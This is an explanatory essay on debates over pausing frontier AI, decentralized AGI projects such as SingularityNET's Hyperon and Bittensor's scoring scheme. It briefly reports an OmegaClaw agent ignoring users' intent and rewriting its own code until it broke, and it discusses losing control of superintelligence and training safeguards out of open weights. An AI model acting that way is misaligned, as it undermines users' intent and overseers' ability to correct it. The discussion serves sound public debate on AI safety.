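The safety researcher Geoffrey Irving thinks Alexander argued against too weak a version of the opposing view. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) defends a reversible pause that one company could begin alone. A company such as OpenAI or Anthropic would announce that it had stopped frontier training runs, and perhaps smaller capabilities experiments. It would move the staff to alignment and products rather than dismiss them. It could define the pause to suit its own teams, which is much easier than agreeing on a definition with competitors. It could then adapt the terms as others joined. If nobody else paused, it would resume training.

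The company would then lose part of its lead if the attempt failed, but it would keep its staff and could still try something like Plan C. Irving says that Alexander admits, deep in the post, that he is arguing against a cruder version. Alexander's definition does require supporters of SURA to have no plan for failure, but a company that intends to resume if nobody follows has such a plan.

They also disagree about game theory. Irving denies that a promise to stop if others stop is always easier to obtain than a promise to stop regardless, even though the company gives up less by making it. A company that makes the conditional promise must decide from ambiguous evidence what its competitors are doing and how they will respond, and companies seldom act on that kind of evidence. His own proposal has some of the same problem, since the company must judge whether its pause has persuaded anyone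 before it resumes. But it would make that judgment with its training runs already stopped, whereas under a conditional promise it would keep racing until the evidence was clear.

Even the AI Futures Project, whose Plan A Alexander champions, favours something similar. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, recommends pausing AI research as soon as possible, without waiting for China to agree, to buy time and show China that the United States is serious. The United States would then negotiate hard for an international deal. Development would resume only if the talks failed and the Chinese government seemed determined to race, and even then it would go as slowly as possible without losing to China.

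Mowshowitz concedes more to Alexander than the title of his post suggests. He accepts that Plan A may fail and that the world should prepare for that, and calls this Alexander's strongest point. He doubts that SURA does much damage to those preparations. Extreme versions might, but he tentatively expects reasonable ones to help even Plan C. He thinks people who quit major labs and raise the alarm obviously have an effect. His basic position is that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason to continue, and he doesn't think Alexander has given one.

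### Would the plan still be good if everyone followed it?

Buterin's essay is partly an appeal to Alexander's own earlier writing. Buterin has admired Alexander since he was a teenager and counts him among his top five heroes. He says he has only medium confidence in his claims, and thinks anyone more confident than that about where AI is going is crazy.

Buterin begins with two views of the future. AI has gone from chatbots in 2024 to proving the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, in 2026. Some people expect it to change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, without yet replacing everything humans do. Buterin thinks they will naturally want all of humanity to share something so important. Others think a superintelligence able to destroy the world may be less than three years away, and they will naturally ask why people who believe this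 are building it at full speed. Many people in frontier labs instead conclude that they should build it first.

Buterin compares Plan C to a post by an American tech entrepreneur that he finds domineering and jingoistic. He grants that Plan C is wise in tone and that Alexander is trying hard to do right in bad circumstances. But he argues that the two plans are "functionally" the same, because both rest on the reasoning that powerful AI is dangerous and "we" are the good people, so we should build it before the bad people do.

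The comparison is unfair to Plan C's later stages, since a nationalist who wins the race has no plan to stop and work on alignment. But the early stages look much the same to outsiders, because the careful company and the nationalist are both speeding up. A Chinese official watching an American lab pull ahead cannot see that it intends to pause in two years.

Buterin then applies a moral test he learned partly from Alexander, which is that people should treat others in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same. Alexander's 2010s essay "Guided by the Beauty of our Weapons" argued that violence works equally well for good and bad people, while logical debate, at its best, works better for people who are right. He therefore called debate an asymmetric weapon and urged people to rely on it. Buterin thinks a race to superintelligence is clearly like violence in this respect,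 because a lead in AI is just as useful to someone with bad aims.

Buterin also cites a Chinese podcast about the Bitcoin block size war, a bitter dispute over how much data each block on Bitcoin's ledger should hold. The hosts describe it as a clash between two ideals that both deserved their followers. Buterin suggests that the average human conflict may be like this. If so, people who are certain they are right and show opponents no mercy are usually attacking others who have equally good grounds for certainty, and to an outsider their behavior looks no different from selfishness.

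Plan C fails the test badly if several groups adopt it at once. EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026) reports Buterin's argument that self-described safety-focused labs could see faster development or weaker safeguards at other such labs as threats. Each would speed up to protect the world from the others. A lead would also reward labs for keeping secrets and trusting fewer and fewer people.

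SURA passes the test easily, since there would be no race if everyone stopped. But Alexander's worry is that not everyone will. A rule that works well when everyone follows it can be disastrous when only the conscientious do, as when a country disarms while its enemies keep their weapons. So the test cannot settle what a careful company should do when its competitors refuse to stop. The test is more damaging to Plan C's assumption that only the right companies will follow the plan. Any company can sincerely believe that it is the careful one, so Plan C would likely lead to a race among self-described good actors.

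Buterin thinks the underlying change is in the culture of the San Francisco Bay Area, where he says AI thinkers have moved from a "large-coalition" mentality to a "small-coalition" one. In his account, they once looked for rules that people with different values could all live under, and now look for the right people to put in charge. EconoTimes reports that he contrasts current debates about which companies, countries or elites should control AI with older ideals of open-source software and internet protocols that anyone may use without permission. By this standard even Plan A looks like a rather small coalition, because two governments would set the pace for everyone else.

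Buterin also defends a narrower version of SURA than the one Alexander criticizes. Alexander's version includes duties for companies and countries. Buterin describes SURA as advice to individuals who work at a frontier lab and believe that it is recklessly building something that could end the world. He advises them to leave and tell the media and governments why. According to EconoTimes, he treats even this as one option among several, which include working on something of purely social benefit and leaving the field quietly and with dignity. Someone could accept this advice and still agree with Alexander that a careful company should not give up its lead.

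### Open weights and a divided model

The essay also defends open-weight labs in China and elsewhere. American critics call some of them "distillation attackers" for allegedly training their models on the answers of stronger closed ones. Buterin says he has a hard time taking the insult seriously. According to EconoTimes, he argues that published weights can reduce the advantage of closed labs and give more people access to defensive tools. He also points out that the closed labs' plans for sharing their wealth mainly cover their own countries' citizens, and that people elsewhere would have no enforceable claim to it.

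This puts him in direct conflict with Plan C. The plan depends on Alexander's careful companies having a lead, which shrinks when another lab copies a frontier model's abilities and publishes the result. The companies then have less time to make their AI safe and, in Buterin's view, less power over everyone else.

Buterin knows that many people find superintelligence more urgent, and open weights more dangerous, than he does. In his essay, he considers how he would approach AI safety if he agreed with them but kept the morality he learned from Alexander. One of his proposals is a "transparent sandbox", which would physically divide a model's weights among several jurisdictions. EconoTimes reports that this is meant to make it harder for any one organization to control all the weights. He offers this separately from d/acc.

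If a model were divided this way, a thief who broke into one site would get only a fragment, and a government that wanted to misuse the model would need the others' cooperation. The hard part would be preventing whoever trains the model from keeping a complete copy, which would require outsiders to watch the training too. The computers would also have to exchange data across borders for every answer, which would probably make the model slow, and a government that held an essential part could shut the model down by withdrawing it. Dividing the weights would also not show whether the model had the right goals. Still, the sandbox resembles the inspected data centers of Plan A in that both keep dangerous AI where rivals can watch one another. Alexander and Buterin agree more about what they want to happen than about what to do if it doesn't.

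### Surrender, or a second doomsday machine

Alexander replied on X within a few days. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes the part where he protests that a mutual pause has always been his first choice and a pause among the careful companies his second. He accepts the risk that those companies will fail to agree, but rejects the idea that if bargaining fails, people should press the better side to surrender.

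He offers four comparisons. He thinks both American parties lie constantly, but he supports the Democrats as the lesser evil and would not ask their candidates to drop out and let the Republicans win. He thinks war is evil, but he would not ask good people to desert the Ukrainian army. He would like a world without nuclear weapons, but he doesn't think any country should give up its own while its enemies keep theirs. He hates Twitter but stays on it, because if honest people left, bad people would dominate the conversation.

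Ben Pace answers with comparisons in which both sides are working toward the same disaster. In the first, drug cartels are arming to overthrow the Mexican government, and a group of citizens arms itself to do so first, promising to arrest the cartels and then restore democracy. Pace asks whether the government, if it stops the cartels, should reward the citizens or arrest them too. In another, a country builds enough nuclear weapons to threaten human extinction, arguing that a worse country was about to do so. In a third, a social network so addictive that its users are dying faces a competitor with the same effects, whose founders promise to fix them after everyone has joined. In the last case, which is closest to real life, a company that worked on AI safety starts to build a doomsday device because its staff are more upstanding than the competition and slightly smarter about safety.

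The two sets of comparisons differ mainly in what happens when the better side wins. A Democratic victory or a successful Ukrainian defence is safe for the world in a way that a superintelligence may not be, even if good people build it. Alexander's nuclear example is the closest to superintelligence, because nuclear weapons are dangerous in anyone's hands. But a warhead has no goals of its own, and a country can keep one for decades without using it. Pace's comparisons fit better if nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, because the better company may then lose control of it just as the worse one would.

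The Mexican and nuclear cases are imperfect analogies because someone in them is strong enough to stop both sides, and the only question is whether to stop the second as well as the first. Alexander is asking what to do when no government will stop anyone. The social network and the doomsday company are fairer tests because the person deciding can only join or refuse. Refusing keeps that person from taking part in the harm, but somebody still has to show that it makes the disaster less likely. Mowshowitz and Irving try to show this by arguing that resignations and pauses can influence others.

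### What Plan C needs to be true

For Plan C to work, the careful companies must be able to solve alignment before their lead runs out. Lifland is the firmest in denying that they can. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China. He doesn't expect researchers to work out how to align superintelligence with high confidence within a year or two, even with AI helping them. MIRI's worry about having only one attempt adds to this doubt. *Introducing Plan A* makes the problem look worse, since it allows about ten years and billions of brilliant AI workers for the research that Plan C would have to fit into a commercial lead. Alexander can answer that a rushed attempt by careful people is still better than none, which is a reason to choose Plan C over something worse but little reason to expect it to succeed.

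Mowshowitz is less sure. He respects the people who think alignment is nearly hopeless under Plan C, but thinks it might be quite doable, though difficult. Decker is the most relaxed and sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone in at least the next three years. According to EconoTimes, Buterin questions whether people can align a powerful system at all, and whether they can separate its capabilities from its safety properties. If they can't separate them, a company that paused to make its AI safer might have to make it more powerful too.

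The leaders must also stop when the time comes. Irving's point about ambiguous evidence applies here, since no clear signal will mark the last safe moment, and a company with a shrinking lead will have a strong incentive to believe that it is still some way off. Amodei, in a passage that Lifland quotes, calls pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but says that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely. That leaves the decision to the company's judgment, which can fail even if nobody lies. *Plan 1 and Plan 2* describes people who want the status of building superintelligence first and persuade themselves that they must do so because they will do it most safely. Others join them for better reasons, but absorb their beliefs and become reluctant to support efforts to stop. The essay acknowledges that this picture is oversimplified.

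Even if the company does stop and does align its AI, the public must still be able to trust the company with that AI. Pace's citizens' militia promises to restore democracy after taking power, but a government would understandably arrest its members anyway. Buterin expects that a small group of executives, advisers and officials would make the decisions, and that most of the world would have no enforceable share in the result.

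Finally, rivals must believe that the leading company means well, or at least not react as if it doesn't. *Introducing Plan A* assumes that the United States and China distrust each other, so it demands an agreement that neither side can cheat on. Plan C has no such protection. As a company approached overwhelming power, rivals would have only its promise to stop and use that power well. Buterin expects this to lead to confrontation and an arms race. Lifland's early pause is meant partly to give China better evidence than a promise.

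People in the safety community are therefore on both sides of this dispute, and Buterin has more allies there than he would among crypto's accelerationists. But he and his allies object to different things. If researchers found a quick and reliable way to align superintelligence, Lifland's main objection to Plan C would largely disappear, while Buterin's would become more urgent because the winning company would have a superintelligence that did exactly what the company wanted.

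## SingularityNET and the argument for a decentralized AGI

Ben Goertzel doubts that any company could keep a superintelligence obedient for long. He still wants people to build AGI quickly, as open-source software on a worldwide computer network with no owner. He founded SingularityNET in 2017 to provide that network. Many builders of decentralized AI say decentralization would limit what AI's owners can do to everyone else. Goertzel goes further and claims it would also give the AI itself better values.

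Goertzel has argued with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the institute that became MIRI, for decades. In 2000 Yudkowsky visited Goertzel's company Webmind to urge it to slow down. Goertzel later worked for a time as the institute's head of research, and they parted on friendly terms without agreeing. In 2005 he published the book that popularized the term "artificial general intelligence". When Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025, Goertzel responded in his newsletter with *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong*. He accepts that AGI might kill everyone but objects to concluding that it almost certainly will.

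### Raising an AGI instead of controlling it

Goertzel's doubts about control come partly from a theory of his friend David Weinbaum, who holds that every living system has a drive to preserve itself and another to grow into something new. In *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, a 2026 debate on Liron Shapira's show Doom Debates, Goertzel said that if developers built a superintelligence that could only answer questions and never change, somebody would connect it to something else and the combined system would start to evolve. This is a prediction about people as much as about machines, and it is far from a proof. He has long held a similar view. In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) thought that no method was likely to guarantee a friendly AGI and looked for ways to improve the odds.

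He compares the alternative to bringing up children. A child raised like an attack dog may turn on its parents, while a warm upbringing often works but is never certain to. For an AGI, he would first build a system with motives at its core, rather than a text predictor with an agent wrapped around it. He would make compassion one of its top goals from the start, then have it grow up doing useful work with people in fields such as education and medicine.

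Shapira objected that it is hard to tell how much of a child's compassion is inborn. Goertzel agreed that the capacity is inborn and that developers would have to build its equivalent. This is a large concession, because parents start with a child whose brain has evolved the capacity for love, while an AGI developer has to create that capacity, which MIRI says nobody knows how to do. Goertzel thinks building it is a major engineering project, comparable to building a laptop or a bridge, and that raising money for it is harder when companies want profit and governments want weapons.

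Goertzel also complains that people use "alignment" for two different things. In the "warm" sense, a system shares human goals. In the "cold" sense, its goals may be quite alien, but it never does anything horrible to people. In *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1* (2026), he calls the cold sense "acatastrophe" and argues that survival requires nothing more. He rejects a proposal by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton to give superintelligence maternal instincts, because it would make human survival depend on the hardest kind of alignment. His own plan also begins by instilling compassion, so it doesn't entirely avoid that difficulty, but he wants other protections in place if the compassion fails.

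Ownership matters so much to him because of his timetable. He expects human-level AGI in about 2029, give or take a few years, and something well beyond human level six to twelve months later. He worries most about the months in between, because people will still be able to direct these systems toward their own ends. He imagines one AGI belonging to Donald Trump and another to Xi Jinping, each rewriting itself as fast as it can to stay ahead of the other. He thinks an AGI would learn the goals of the organization it first served, such as profit for a company or victory for an army.

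Goertzel is more relaxed about the period after superintelligence. Separate AIs could exchange parts of their minds directly, and he expects them to merge into a "mindplex", something between a society and a single mind. He argues that cooperating agents can solve more problems than agents that hide things from one another. But when Shapira asked about selfish AIs, Goertzel granted that a malevolent mindplex was also possible, so the outcome still depends on the values the AIs bring into it.

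Goertzel describes himself as closer to d/acc than to e/acc, though he is less worried about extinction than Buterin is. When Shapira asked whether he would double the speed of everyone's AI research if he could, Goertzel said he would, partly because he thinks his own group would still reach AGI first.

### The orthogonality thesis

Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom have long defended the orthogonality thesis, the claim that a machine could be a brilliant engineer and care only about making paper clips, or about almost anything else. Goertzel told Shapira that the thesis was "very dishonest and misleading", though he thinks the literal claim is probably true.

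Shapira clarified this by separating three claims. The weakest is that an extremely intelligent mind with terrible values exists among all possible minds. A stronger claim is that such minds are common. The last is that people will build one. Goertzel thinks the first is probably right, is unsure about the second, and says only the last matters. He argues that developers will start from human culture and the purpose of serving at least some humans. They won't pick a mind at random, he says, just as he didn't pick his children at random.

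MIRI needs the weakest claim only to rule out the hope that any sufficiently intelligent machine will work out for itself that it should be kind. Its prediction of disaster depends on the last claim, which it supports with a separate argument about inner alignment. Showing that random minds are irrelevant does not answer that argument, because a developer can try carefully to give an AGI good values and still fail. Goertzel can grant that evil geniuses are possible, but he needs to show that the AGI people are likely to build, or at least the one he wants to build, will probably have good values and keep them.

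Goertzel's evidence for a link between intelligence and kindness comes from animals and language models. Mammals are generally more intelligent than reptiles and show more warmth, and humans extend their sympathy more widely than most other mammals. But mammals also nurse their young, and many live in groups, which could explain much of their warmth independently of intelligence. No AI has that evolutionary history. Goertzel also points out that developers can influence language models' behaviour through training, which suggests that machines can learn values. But the same training can teach bad values, and Goertzel himself warns that anyone who holds a model's weights can train its safeguards away.

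He also says he has a reasonably rigorous mathematical argument that a superintelligence which is already compassionate, and has the right architecture, would probably stay compassionate as it rewrote itself. Roughly, a system with enough computing power could simulate the effects of a change before making it, and reject any change that would damage its goals. He has no comparable argument for the period he fears most, when a system is only just at human level and can't model itself as well.

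He also told Shapira that he had tried and failed to convince himself that an AGI that starts out nasty would become kind. The stability argument may count against him here, because a system able to protect good goals from its own mistakes could presumably protect bad ones in the same way. His case for decentralization depends on the possibility that a nasty AGI would stay nasty. If intelligence reliably led to compassion, an army's AGI would become gentler as it became more intelligent, and it would hardly matter who had owned it.

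Goertzel and his opponents disagree less about whether beneficial AGI is possible than his reply to their book suggests. He accuses Yudkowsky and Soares of treating it as impossible, but a commenter on his post pointed out that their warning is about superintelligence built with anything remotely like current technologies. Goertzel doesn't think scaled-up language models will produce AGI, and he says his own system works very differently. The remaining disagreement depends largely on whether his system is different enough to fall outside their warning.

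### What Hyperon is and how much of it exists

Hyperon is a software framework that combines neural networks with older approaches to AI. Its memory, the Atomspace, stores knowledge as a network of linked facts, rules and programs. One component uses Probabilistic Logic Networks to draw uncertain conclusions from them. Another writes candidate programs, tests them and develops the more successful ones, roughly as evolution does. A third allocates the system's limited attention among tasks. All of them share a programming language, MeTTa, in which programs can rewrite themselves.

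Goertzel expects two benefits for safety. A person could read the logical steps behind a decision, which is very hard with a neural network. He also thinks Hyperon could run on large numbers of ordinary computers. If he is right, a pause enforced through data centers, such as Buterin's or the one in Plan A, would not stop it. He writes as though AGI is certain to be decentralized and the only choice left is which kind to have. That would be true if Hyperon reached AGI, but if AGI turns out to need enormous data centers, governments will still be able to control it.

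By the spring of 2026 the basic infrastructure existed "in early but scalable form", according to Goertzel in *OpenBGI is Building its Initial Network*, but the full human-level architecture did not exist. The most visible product is OmegaClaw, an agent that connects an ordinary language model to Hyperon's memory and reasoning. Its core is only about two hundred lines of MeTTa. A user can suggest an improvement in conversation, and the agent can rewrite its own code while it talks.

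OmegaClaw has also given Goertzel his first practical experience of misalignment. He told Shapira that the agent sometimes completely misunderstands what its user wants and does something else, and that it has occasionally changed its own code so badly that it stopped working. His team now has it test changes on a clone first. At the time of the debate, OmegaClaw did not yet have the sophisticated goal system that is meant to make Hyperon compassionate, but Goertzel hoped to add it by the end of the summer. In August, he described preliminary versions of another system, OmegaHive, in *Seeding RSI Toward ASI*. He hopes OmegaHive will turn the work of coding agents into cumulative progress toward AGI.

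Goertzel reports a more encouraging episode in *Wild Times in the AGI Lab*. An OmegaClaw agent named Max prompted him to write an abstract paper about honesty, then applied the paper's ideas to its own past behaviour and modified itself accordingly. He finds this meaningful because the subject was ethical. The episode does show that an agent with a good memory can connect a principle to its own record. But language models are trained on many human confessions and resolutions to do better, so a convincing confession or resolution from an agent is weak evidence of how it will behave when honesty would put it at a disadvantage.

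### The Alliance, its token and its blockchain

SingularityNET runs a marketplace for AI services. In 2024 it joined Fetch.ai, which develops AI agents, and Ocean Protocol, a data market, in the Artificial Superintelligence Alliance, and the three agreed to merge their tokens. Ocean's foundation withdrew from the Alliance in October 2025. Miller (2026) reports in *Ben Goertzel Critiques Government Control of AI Companies* that the shared token, which still trades as FET, was in use across SingularityNET by June 2026. Shapira gave the token's total market value as $541 million at the time of the debate.

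The token has several uses. SingularityNET pays developers with tokens it kept from its first sale. Goertzel also imagines a professional paying $500 a month for an AI assistant. The payment might be in dollars, but the system would automatically convert it into tokens, and the assistant could spend some of them on help from other agents. These uses fund the network and give people a reason to join it, but they don't directly affect what an AGI would value. Token holders may also vote on how the network runs, which matters more for values.

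The Alliance's own blockchain, ASI:Chain, is meant to connect these parts. Its smart contracts will use MeTTa, the language Hyperon uses for reasoning. DefiLlama's *SingularityNET CEO on the ASI Alliance and the future of decentralised AGI* quotes Goertzel on what agents need from such a chain, including memory, very small payments and a way to settle disputes. Goertzel once expected the main network in the third quarter of 2025, according to CryptoNewz's *Blockchain Powers $25 B Decentralized AGI Drive, Shielding Innovation From Big Tech*. But by the 2026 debate he had moved the date to around the end of that year.

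Even when the blockchain is running, little of the AI's reasoning will happen on it. Mafrur (2025) reviewed the leading AI-token projects and found that many rely heavily on off-chain computation and have limited on-chain intelligence. Goertzel also plans to keep most reasoning off the chain, where it is faster and cheaper, and to use the ledger for coordination, payment and a few sensitive decisions.

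Goertzel is now setting up another organization, OpenBGI, short for "open beneficial general intelligence". A foundation would hold the open-source code and a mission that nobody could revoke, and a company would sell products. He wants to avoid what he says happened at OpenAI, where the non-profit had "no money and no teeth", so commercial interests took over once the software worked. Goertzel says nobody should trust any one party with the first AGI, himself included. But his own colleagues now do much of the work on Hyperon, and he admits that the people who create the network will have a privileged position for a while.

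### Would many participants produce good values?

Goertzel writes that an AGI is far less likely to have narrow and destructive goals when thousands or millions of people contribute to it and govern it. He gives several reasons, most of which would apply equally to a system with one owner.

One of Goertzel's reasons for favoring a decentralized AGI is that the network's goal would be a blend of its participants' goals, which he considers structurally closer to human welfare than profit or national power. How close depends on who participates. Developers, token holders and paying customers are a wider group than a company's board, but they are still only part of humanity. Goertzel worries about people in the Central African Republic who may lose their work to AI and be unable to pay their phone bills. Such people would have little say in a network that runs on tokens. And if most participants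 want to make money, the blended goal will also favor making money.

Goertzel also argues that an AGI's early experience could shape its values. One that teaches children and helps doctors might learn better habits than one that sells advertising or selects military targets. This is plausible, and it is the closest he comes to explaining how a system would learn different values. But it depends on the work, and an open marketplace attracts whatever work customers will pay for, which might be mostly financial trading. An AGI trained by a single committed hospital could learn better habits than one that works for many speculators.

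Diverse training data might also help by keeping an AGI from learning only one culture's assumptions. A talk notice from the Lifeboat Foundation lists it among Goertzel's means of making decentralized AGI robust, along with votes on major upgrades and tools that let communities audit the system. But the big companies' models have already learned from much of the internet, so a system with a single owner can also have varied data. Someone still has to decide which lessons the system should act on when the data conflict.

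Goertzel also compares decentralized AGI to open-source software, which he says is often safer because outsiders can find its faults. This works when people can recognize a fault. Programmers can usually agree that a program has crashed, but they may not agree that an AGI gives too much weight to economic growth. Readable reasoning would help them notice the AGI's priorities, but that readability comes from Hyperon's design and doesn't depend on decentralization. A company could run Hyperon and publish its reasoning, and a decentralized network could still run a model that nobody understands.

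The most convincing argument for decentralization is that no single owner could order the AGI to change its goals. If developers had managed to make it compassionate, a new chief executive or a general could not simply retrain it for another purpose. Developers would still have to find a way to give the AGI good values in the first place. Decentralization would also preserve bad values, since it may prevent someone from correcting a mistake.

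Goertzel uses analogies and arguments to support the claim that broad participation would help give an AGI good values. Nobody has trained comparable systems under single and distributed ownership and compared the values they learned. The OmegaClaw experiments can't settle the question either, because they test Hyperon's components, not the effect of ownership. They could be more informative if separate communities trained their own agents on different tasks and let outsiders test them.

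Goertzel thinks that whether decentralization is safe depends on seven "hinges", including how suddenly AI improves, whether attack is easier than defence, and whether the people in charge are both well-meaning and competent. He admits that large token holders could capture a network's votes and that his colleagues have no proven way to prevent this. He also admits that a group planning a plague might need an AGI only a tenth as intelligent as the global network. He offers little in reply except that companies' secrets leak too.

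### Making the network hard to copy

If the software is open, someone could copy a well-raised AGI and give it worse goals. Goertzel's *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 2* proposes a defence that he calls cryptographic laterality. He states the aim as a condition on three quantities. One is the ability of the whole live network. Another is the greatest ability an attacker could extract and run separately on a given budget and within a given time. Between them should lie the danger line, the ability at which a separate system could cause a catastrophe:

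ability of any stolen part < danger line < ability of the whole network

To get there, he looks for something that makes the network as a whole intelligent but that no part has by itself. His main candidate is skill at choosing which logical step to take next. There are always far too many possible steps to try them all, so the system has to learn from experience which kinds tend to work. What it learns in biology, finance and other fields could combine into general habits of reasoning that it would not learn from any single field.

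The network would split those combined habits into encrypted pieces and spread them over many computers, so a thief who broke into one machine would find nothing usable. The computers would work out an agent's next step together, using a cryptographic method that reveals the result but not the pieces. To save time and money, the network would do this only for the most sensitive choices and leave ordinary reasoning unprotected.

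An attacker could still watch the network's answers for a long time and train an imitation. Goertzel would limit and monitor queries, and hopes that the network will change too quickly to imitate well. One person might also pose as many participants and so control enough computers to approve a request. Legitimate participants could ask for something terrible. The defence would be weakest at the start, before the network had learned much worth protecting. The proposal is still a draft, with some of the mathematics worked out.

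If it worked, it would make the project less open. Goertzel's case for Hyperon depends on people being able to inspect how it reasons, but the part that guides its most important reasoning would be hidden from auditors as well as thieves. He suggests audit records and proofs that disclose selected facts. These may be enough to show that the network followed its rules, but perhaps not that the hidden habits are good.

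Copying also lets people in open-source projects escape bad leadership. When they lose confidence in whoever runs a project, they can take the code and start their own version. Under Goertzel's scheme, they could take the code but would have to leave most of the intelligence behind. If large token holders captured the network, everyone else's threat to leave would therefore be much weaker.

### The answer to Bernie Sanders

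In June 2026 Goertzel applied the same distrust of single owners to the state. Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed that Americans share in AI by owning part of the big companies, without building an alternative to them. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, he argued that humanity should benefit from AI because AI learned from humanity's accumulated knowledge. A one-time 50% tax, paid in stock, would put half of each large AI company into a public fund. The government would get voting shares and as many board seats as the other owners, so that it could block harmful decisions, and the fund would make payments to the public.

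Goertzel opposed the idea. Miller reports that he argued that giving control of AI to a single entity, whether a corporation or a government, could concentrate power dangerously and hold back useful applications. He wants open-source, decentralized development instead. He told Shapira that in the 1990s he was "sort of an anarcho-socialist" who found the libertarians in futurist circles annoying, so his is hardly a standard free-market complaint. He also said that a democratic world government managing AGI for the common good was a pleasant idea, but that he didn't expect to see one in the next few years.

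Sanders's plan is milder than full nationalization. Half the votes would let the government veto a company's decisions but not run the company alone, which might restrain executives who now answer mainly to investors. Goertzel's objection is stronger when the companies are considered together, because one government would hold a veto in all of them, and a president who wanted to misuse AI would have legal influence over every board. The fund would also serve only Americans, and Goertzel thinks no country is big enough to contain AGI.

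Still, under Sanders's plan, citizens would have a claim on the fund, and some influence through elections, without having to buy tokens, write code or pay for a subscription. Both men say they want AI to belong to everyone, but Goertzel relies on people to join his network, and those who do may be richer and more technically skilled than the rest.

Fortune (2026) judged the bill unlikely to become law, noting that many of the most valuable AI companies were making no profit to share. By September Sanders had moved further from Goertzel's position. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), he announced legislation to ban superintelligence permanently and renewed his call for a pause on advanced AI. Goertzel had written the year before that halting AGI was next to impossible, and that trying would leave AGI to the least scrupulous developers or a small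 elite.

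## Bittensor and alignment by economic incentive

Goertzel hopes that a network's participants will pass good values on to an AGI. The builders of Bittensor, one of the largest token networks for AI, rely instead on the fact that people tend to do what pays. Their network constantly issues new tokens and gives many of them to people whose AI work scores well. If the scoring is good, even selfish people should produce useful machine intelligence without a company to manage them.

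*Bittensor, the AI-linked cryptocurrency founded by a former Google engineer, just halved* (Weiss, 2025) reports that Jacob Steeves, the engineer, founded Bittensor in 2019 and modelled it on Bitcoin. Bitcoin pays computers that compete to process and secure its transactions. Steeves wanted computers to compete at AI instead, and hoped that together they would form a bigger supercomputer than any government or corporation could build. Bittensor caps the supply of its token, TAO, at 21 million and halves the rate of issue from time to time. The first halving, in December 2025, cut the rate from 7,200 to 3,600 tokens a day. *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets* (Maymin, 2026) calculates that a day's new tokens were worth about $1.2 million in March 2026. Maymin works at a business school and co-owns a project on the network.

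### A market made of smaller markets

Bittensor consists of 128 smaller markets called subnets, each with its own task, such as generating text or predicting how proteins fold. The subnet's owner defines the task and how to score it, miners do the work, and validators test and score the miners. By default, 18% of a subnet's rewards go to the owner, 41% to the miners, and 41% to the validators and the people who stake tokens behind them. Each subnet pays these rewards in its own token, which investors can buy with TAO.

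Bittensor's builders consider scoring the hard part. *Yuma Consensus* points out that a storage network can use cryptography to check that a computer has kept a file. There is no such proof that an essay is good, so validators have to judge it. Honest validators will sometimes disagree, which makes dishonest scores harder to detect. A few validators could team up with a few miners, give them top marks and share the proceeds.

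### How scores become pay

Yuma consensus is Bittensor's defence against such groups. Each validator divides its marks among the miners so that they add up to 1. About every 72 minutes by default, the network combines the marks, giving each validator a weight in proportion to its stake. For each miner, it looks for the highest score that validators with at least half the stake support, where a validator supports every score up to the one it gave. It then cuts any higher score down to that level:

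consensus score = highest score supported by at least half the stake

miner's ranking = sum of (stake × the lower of the validator's score and the consensus score)

Suppose three validators score one miner:

| Validator | Share of stake | Score given | Score counted | Stake × score counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.080 |
| B | 0.35 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.105 |
| C | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.075 |
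| Total | 1.00 | | | 0.260 |

Only C supports a score of 0.9, and C holds just a quarter of the stake. B and C both support 0.3 and together hold 0.60 of the stake, so scores are capped at 0.3. The miner's ranking is 0.26, but it would have been 0.41 if C's score had counted in full. The cap never raises a low score, so A's 0.2 still lowers the ranking a little. The network then pays each miner according to its share of the total of all miners' rankings.

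Validators also have money at stake in their scores. A validator builds up "bonds" with the miners it rates well and earns more when those miners do. The bonds adjust gradually, so a validator that is early to recognize a good miner profits when the others catch up. A validator could instead copy everyone else's scores without testing any miners. Bittensor's *Consensus-based Weights* describes a feature meant to make copying less profitable by rewarding early discovery.

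The developers tested the method on simulated networks of 512 participants in which honest validators held 60% of the stake. When validators on the same side gave identical scores, honest miners had to supply 60% of the useful work for the honest side to keep its share of the stake. As the scores varied more, the requirement rose to 67% and then 73%. The protection is therefore weaker when quality is a matter of opinion, as it often is with AI.

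### What a majority can do

All these guarantees assume that holders of most of the stake are honest. The formula measures agreement weighted by stake, so it works the same way for a corrupt majority as for an honest one. Suppose A and B are partners who own a worthless miner. They both give it 0.9, and C gives it 0. Since A and B hold 75% of the stake, the consensus score is 0.9 and the miner's ranking is 0.675. C then finds an excellent miner and gives it 0.9, but A and B give it 0. The highest score backed by half the stake is now 0, so the network cuts C's honest score to 0 and the excellent miner earns nothing.

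Changing the threshold wouldn't solve this. If a score needed the support of 70% of the stake, a group with just over 30% could keep any miner's score low, and if it needed only 30%, the same group could raise a miner's score. Subnet owners can't change the threshold themselves, according to Bittensor's *kappa*, because only the network's central governance controls it.

### Who holds the stake

Lui and Sun (2025), in *Bittensor Protocol*, measured how easily a small group could get such a majority. They collected about 6.7 million daily records from March 2023 to February 2025, covering 121,567 wallets in all 64 subnets then active. In the median subnet, the richest 1% of wallets held about 90% of the stake and received 24% of the rewards. In more than half of the subnets, fewer than 1% of wallets could form a majority. Larger and older subnets were less concentrated. Both researchers work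 at FLock.io, which has its own token network, but their data come from a public ledger.

The 90% figure somewhat overstates the problem, because most of the wallets belonged to miners, whose pay isn't calculated from their own stake. Among validators alone, the top 1% still held about two-thirds of the stake in the median subnet. Even that number is hard to interpret, because one person can own many wallets and a large validator may represent many small holders who delegated their stake to it.

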